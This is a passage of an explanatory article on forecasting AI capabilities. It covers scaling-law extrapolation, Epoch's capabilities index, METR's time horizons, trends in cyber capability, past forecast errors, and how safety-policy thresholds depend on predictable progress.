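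They fitted the curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, and tested them on 30 models above that limit. The tasks included two kinds of arithmetic, unscrambling words and questions in Persian, all of which Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent. For arithmetic, they lowered the limit to a quarter of that compute because too many of the weaker models were already nearly perfect. The forecasts were much more accurate than those based on training compute alone. They also registered their curves in advance, and four months later the curves predicted the performance of 20 newer models well, including one with 405 billion parameters. In another test, they used only weaker models to forecast how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent.

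These forecasts start from the larger model's scores on standard benchmarks, which are available only once the model exists. To make a forecast before training the model, a developer would first have to predict those scores from compute, which would add another source of error.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, forecast the best results that developers can expect from a given amount of pre-training compute. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the score that 98 per cent of models with that compute stay below after any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and checked it on models from the next, across four periods ending in March 2025.

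On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the old boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. This is a loose margin, since it allows anywhere from none to 4 per cent of models to exceed a boundary that 2 per cent should exceed. The average error across all six benchmarks was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a boundary that ignored compute. The boundary failed mainly on competition-level mathematics, where newer models exceeded it too often. The test covered only amounts of compute that both periods shared, so it shows that the link between compute and the best scores was fairly stable over time, but not that the curves extend to larger models.

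### How the wrong options upset a forecast

Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to forecast partly because it depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the correct one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the correct option's probability correlates less strongly with compute once it is divided by the total probability of all the listed options. Accuracy, which depends only on whether the correct option has the largest share of that total, correlates with compute even less strongly.

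Two invented questions, each with two options, show why. As the model grows, the probability it assigns to the correct answer rises from 2 to 8 per cent on both questions.

| Question and model | Probability of correct option | Probability of wrong option | Correct option's share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First question, small model | 2% | 3% | 40% | Wrong |
| First question, large model | 8% | 4% | 67% | Right |
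| Second question, small model | 2% | 1% | 67% | Right |
| Second question, large model | 8% | 12% | 40% | Wrong |

Both models have an accuracy of 50 per cent, even though the correct answers became four times as probable. Using the correct option's share as a continuous score would not show this increase, because its average also stays the same.

Adding more questions does not remove the problem, because the effects of probability moving between wrong options do not cancel out. Each effect depends on whether one of those options was close to overtaking the correct one. The forecaster would have to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues think this may be possible, because the probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together. But for a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied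 by several orders of magnitude. Wu and Lo handle such differences more coarsely, by using separate curves for easy and hard questions.

### Tasks without a usable trend

On many tasks, the trend in small models' scores is too irregular to forecast large models' scores. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study, comparing models' scores with the models' loss on a separate collection of text. Scores followed a simple curve closely on only 18 tasks (39 per cent). On the others, they fell, changed direction, jumped, were noisy or showed no trend.

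The 39 per cent figure describes the shapes of curves, not how often forecasts succeed, because Lourie, Hu and Cho did not hold back larger models to test predictions. They also classed steep S-shaped curves as irregular, although Ruan and colleagues forecast several such curves well.

A task's trend also depends on the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which gave the models a different number of options. BoolQ showed a trend in the first study and none in the second, whose models covered too narrow a range of loss. The text used to measure loss matters too. Models trained on two web datasets followed the same curve on HellaSwag when Lourie, Hu and Cho measured loss on web text, but different curves when they measured it on code. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, switching from web text to code reversed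 which training dataset seemed better. A developer therefore can't assume that a curve from someone else's models will apply to its own.

### When loss is a reliable guide

Loss is a much better guide to downstream performance when the training data stay the same. Mayilvahanan and colleagues report in *LLMs on the Line* (2025) that changing the training data had the largest effect on the relationship between the two. Models trained on the same data to a similar loss performed very similarly on downstream tasks, even if they differed in other ways. Lourie, Cho and colleagues checked this with two transformer designs that put the normalisation layers, which keep a network's internal values in a stable range, in different positions. On several simple tasks, both designs followed the same curve of accuracy against loss.

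This lets a developer compare designs without forecasting any particular ability, since the design that reaches a given loss with less compute should also reach the matching abilities with less compute. It does not show which abilities come with a loss that no model has reached, and it does not rule out the differences between seeds that other researchers have found on single tasks.

The loss itself is predictable even from very small models, but only after a thorough search for good training settings, such as the learning rate. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million, which took about 60 times the compute of the largest model in the fit. Trying 16 settings per size was too few to reveal a law. With 64, the law was visible but forecast poorly, and with 256 it forecast accurately. Small models need a thorough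 search because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of randomly chosen settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. The search is still practical, since one run of a 1-billion-parameter model takes as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million.

Longer extrapolations run into a statistical limit. When Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted laws to separate samples of 128 runs per size, the laws agreed near the data but gave very different values for E, the loss that remains at any size. For example, suppose that a model with 4 million parameters has a loss of 3.5 and one with 40 million has a loss of 2.7. A law with E = 1.5 and a law with E = 2.0 can both match these results exactly, but their forecasts diverge:

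| Parameters | Forecast with E = 1.5 | Forecast with E = 2.0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 2.22 | 2.33 | 0.11 |
| 4 billion | 1.93 | 2.15 | 0.22 |
| 40 billion | 1.76 | 2.07 | 0.31 |

Measuring more model sizes narrows the range of possible values for E, but small measurement errors leave it uncertain until the curve begins to flatten. Lourie, Cho and colleagues therefore advise against choosing a design by its extrapolated loss alone.

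### What forecasters predict best

Loss is the easiest quantity to forecast. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss extrapolated the furthest of these tests. The remaining problems are mostly in careful tuning and measurement.

In Ruan and colleagues' data, a measure of general ability, calculated as a weighted average of all eight benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation between models. Within each model family, it rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on their own benchmarks and found that only the first of the three main measures clearly rose with compute. Forecasts based on compute can therefore predict a model's general level better than its particular strengths.

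Performance on single tasks is harder to forecast. The successful forecasts mostly relied on small models that already had some measurable ability, or on the larger model's scores on other tasks. Without either, the best tested forecasts reached models trained with about four times as much compute as the small ones. Forecasters also cannot reliably tell in advance which tasks will follow a regular curve.

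The date at which a model will cross a threshold is the hardest thing to forecast, because it depends on the threshold, how fast developers increase compute and how much their methods improve. If a developer quadruples its compute every year, a fourfold lead in compute gives one year's warning, and an error of 0.1 in the threshold loss can move the date by about 19 months. Better methods can move it much further. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the score a 13-billion-parameter model could reach on competition-level mathematics rose from 3 to 94 per cent between the earliest and latest models in their data, which run from 2022 to 2026.

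## Frontier models over time and the record of forecasts

A new frontier model, one of the most capable at its release, usually differs from its predecessor in compute, data, reinforcement learning and the tools it can use. The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon, two widely used measures of progress over calendar time, each combine results on many tasks into one number.

### How an index merges many benchmarks

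A single benchmark covers only a short stretch of progress, because older models fail almost every question and newer ones answer almost all of them. The research group Epoch AI therefore joins many benchmarks into one scale. Its index is based on item-response theory, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out. This branch of statistics estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of test items together. A common form is

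expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s sets how steeply benchmark scores rise with capability. Because some models have been scored on several benchmarks, Epoch can use the overlap to compare two models that were never scored on the same one. The units are arbitrary. According to Globaia, a site that charts the index, Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the difference between two scores is meaningful. Old scores also change when Epoch refits the index.

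Merging benchmarks into one index hides jumps on single benchmarks, partly by averaging. If 20 benchmarks had equal weight and a model's result on one implied a gain of 20 points while the rest implied none, its index would rise by about one point. That is too little to notice, since the 90 per cent interval for a typical frontier model is several points wide.

Under the formula, steady gains in capability also produce steep gains on particular tests. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.5, a model at 155 would score 8 per cent, one at 160 would score 50 per cent and one at 165 would score 92 per cent. If the best models gain 14 points a year on the index, their score on this benchmark would rise from 8 to 92 per cent in less than nine months.

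Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to finish the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 per cent of runs at its base difficulty. A run is won or lost as a whole, so better individual decisions can raise the win rate sharply. At the hardest difficulty, the best model won only 20 per cent of runs and most others won almost none.

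### The trend since 2024

Epoch AI fitted straight lines to the scores of models that set a new record on release. The record rose by about 6 points a year among ordinary language models and has risen by 14 a year since September 2024 among reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. The table compares some of the records with the line for reasoning models. Epoch fitted that line to 13 models released up to June 2026, so its value in the last row is a forecast.

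| Model | Release | Score | Trend on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 137.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 167.9 |

None of the 13 models was more than about 2 points from the line, but Claude Fable 5.2 was 6 points above it, or about five months ahead. Its score was at the upper edge of Epoch's 90 per cent prediction interval for that date, about 164 to 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, called the jump notable but "just one data point". Epoch had changed its statistical method since fitting the line, though this moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average.

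With reasoning models, the trend in scores jumped and also became steeper. On the day OpenAI released o1-mini, the trend line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for ordinary models was at 132.6, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the older rate. But o1-mini's own score was within the 90 per cent interval around the older trend, so a forecaster could not have identified the break from that model alone.

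The date and size of the break depend on the analysis. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that progress sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024, before the first reasoning models, and that METR's time horizon began growing 40 per cent faster in October of that year. The timing fits the growing use of reinforcement learning but does not prove it was the cause. Epoch AI also cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

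### Time horizons, and why they are getting harder to measure

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. It then fits a curve to an AI agent's success rate:

success rate = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how steeply success falls with task length, and h is the 50 per cent time horizon, the length at which the agent should succeed half the time. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes and GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes. These horizons are measured in human time, and the agents usually work several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the tasks are mostly self-contained software problems, and that a two-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do everything a person can do in two hours.

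Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) put the doubling time of models' time horizon, the length of tasks they can finish, at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, with no very large jumps. METR published new measurements in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) recounts that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or about tenfold each year.

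Measuring time horizons has become harder because few test tasks are long enough. METR warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable on its previous set of 228 tasks. In February 2026, it estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a mistake in the fitting method lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent but affected earlier models less. The new set has longer tasks, but the times humans need for most of them are estimates.

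The growth rate of METR's time horizons is easier to establish than their absolute length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tried different ways of treating the human task times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. A systematic error in those times could still make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, which equals about four months of progress at the current rate.

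Measuring AI ability by how long tasks take people can also create an apparent jump. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were almost as easy for AI as tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes therefore requires much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model that improved steadily would appear to improve suddenly between 3 and 30 minutes.

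METR also added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed tests of AI for METR's researchers to use, but the staff found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal adds that Claude Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. There are too few such tasks to fit a trend.

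### From reliability to length

Suppose that a task has n steps, that each succeeds independently with probability p, and that the agent cannot recover from a mistake. It completes the task with probability p^n, the same rule that makes exact-match scores on long sums rise steeply. The length at which its success rate is s is then

n = ln(s)/ln(p)

| Success per step | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success | Length at 99% success |
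|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 99.5% | 138 steps | 45 steps | 2 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |

Halving the error rate per step doubles the length of task a model can complete. A test of single steps would show a gain of only half a percentage point between the first two rows, which looks like stagnation. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes this argument and shows that task length can grow exponentially while gains in step accuracy keep shrinking.

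Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the same rule for METR's tasks, with a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human. The rule predicts that the 80 per cent horizon is about a third of the 50 per cent horizon. Ord changed his mind after later fits to METR's data suggested that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curve cannot support that conclusion, because tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose agents fail 0.1 per cent of steps on easy tasks and 2 per cent on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. The average failure rate starts at 1.05 per cent per step. After 200 steps, nearly all the surviving attempts are at easy tasks, so the average has fallen to 0.14 per cent, even though no task has become easier.

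Repeated attempts confirm that some tasks are consistently harder for a model than others. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent expected if the attempts were independent. Among tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third and never solved another third. A 50 per cent horizon therefore does not mean that a model will succeed half the time when it retries a task it failed.

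Step accuracy also depends on the length of the whole task. Zhao doubled the number of steps requested in four experiments with two open reasoning models, and accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions, fell every time. Longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the drop. A prediction of even odds of success at 138 steps, based on 99.5 per cent step accuracy on short tasks, would therefore probably be too optimistic unless the agent could correct its own mistakes. The formula explains why small gains in reliability can matter so much, but it is a poor way to estimate from short tests how long a task an agent can complete.

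### Claude Mythos Preview and hacking

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability, so that they could use it to secure their software. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

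The two results can both be right, because they concern different abilities. An exploit may require several steps to all succeed, so a moderate improvement at each step could produce a sharp rise in working exploits without a similar rise in the number of flaws found.

The size of the lead also depends on the comparison. Mantell and Stewart report that Mythos Preview scored 165 on a cybersecurity-only version of Epoch's index. That was 8 points above GPT-5.4, released in March, but only 3 above GPT-5.5, released in April. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had reached 171, so scores on this index kept rising rather than pausing until the trend caught up with Mythos Preview. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

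A forecaster watching only the general index could have missed the episode. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June as a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, was half a point above the general trend. The comparison is indirect because Fable 5 came out two months later, but the result is consistent with a large advance in one field that barely raised the average.

The episode also affects estimates of how fast Anthropic is improving. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, re-plotted METR's chart of Anthropic's models and suggested a one-off jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR had rejected a jump alone as the explanation. With so few models, a jump is hard to distinguish from a change of slope, but only a steeper slope would keep widening the lead.

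### Forecasts and outcomes

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) were furthest off. AI experts came closer but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, was also far too low. The table compares his forecast with some other expectations.

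| Source | Expectation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Cotra | Horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About 12 hours by February and a working week by November |
| Greenblatt | Horizon of 8 hours by August 2025, if progress was very fast | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Epoch AI | Index of about 168 in early November 2026 | 174 |

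A forecaster who underestimates general progress by six months' worth can underestimate a benchmark score by 62 points. On the invented benchmark described earlier, gaining 7 index points raises a model's score from 32 to 94 per cent, and at the recent rate that gain takes half a year. FrontierMath's slope may be different.

Cotra made the 24-hour forecast in January, giving a 60 per cent chance of a result between 15 and 40 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The longest measured horizon was then about five hours, and the historical trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. The November figure also suggests the forecast was too low, although it is not a clean test because it comes from a new set of tasks.

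Forecasts have also been too high, as Greenblatt's case shows. There were reasonable arguments that a large increase in reinforcement learning would bring an 8-hour horizon by August 2025, but growth was only about 50 per cent faster than the historical rate. The low forecasts for 2026 are also not independent evidence, because one unexpected acceleration would make them all too low.

### Whether benchmark trends overstate real work

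The most direct challenge to these trends is *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the author and investor Ramez Naam (2026), which compared them with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. In these data, the time horizon at 80 per cent success was about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam converted the same models' scores on Epoch's index into estimated horizons on METR's benchmark, which were 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

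Some of this gap is expected. METR says its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that agents do worse on messy tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks set by its own employees than on METR's original tasks. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, and none of the models reliably met its standards. They did best on well-defined coding and data analysis.

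Naam's ratios are less certain than the existence of a gap, because they compare measured internal use with an extrapolated benchmark horizon. According to Naam, critics object that Epoch's index may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks could greatly reduce the 80 per cent horizon. If a tenth of tasks are impossible at every length, an agent has to solve 89 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. On METR's curve with β equal to 1, this halves the 80 per cent horizon. If more than a fifth are impossible, there is no 80 per cent horizon.

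Naam also argues that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than the benchmark trends. Slower growth would matter more for forecasting than a constant gap, which would delay a milestone without changing the rate of progress. But the OpenAI comparison covers only June to October 2026, a short period for estimating a growth rate.

The same forecast can look too slow or too fast depending on the measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged progress to be several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI development, because AI was already speeding up AI research. Naam, however, found that the scenario overstated internal task horizons by a factor of more than 100.

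### Why safety policies depend on smooth progress

Some AI companies have policies that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated capability threshold. Testing takes time, and a company that acts only after a model fails a test may act too late. It can leave a margin by treating a lower score as the signal to prepare. The margin has to cover expected progress before the next test and any departure from the trend:

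margin = rate of progress × time between tests + allowance for a jump

Epoch's index is a convenient scale for an example, though it does not measure danger. The upper end of its prediction interval for November was about 6 points above the trend, and that gap can serve as the allowance.

| Rate of progress | Margin with tests every 3 months | Margin with tests every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 9.5 points | 13 points |
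| 28 points a year | 13 points | 20 points |

If progress doubles in speed, a company has to test twice as often to keep the same margin. It still needs the same allowance for a jump, because a new model can exceed the trend however recently the company tested the last one. A general index is a poor guide to the margin needed for a particular danger. Epoch's estimate of Mythos Preview's lead implies that a margin of six months of ordinary progress in exploiting software flaws would have been too small.

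A company can also act on a forecast before it observes the capability in a model. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI progress, which applies if the company observes or expects that acceleration. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

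This approach gives earlier warning than waiting for a test result, but outsiders have to be able to judge the forecast. Five days before the filing, METR had estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. Other forecasters therefore cannot use that evidence to judge whether the trend will continue.
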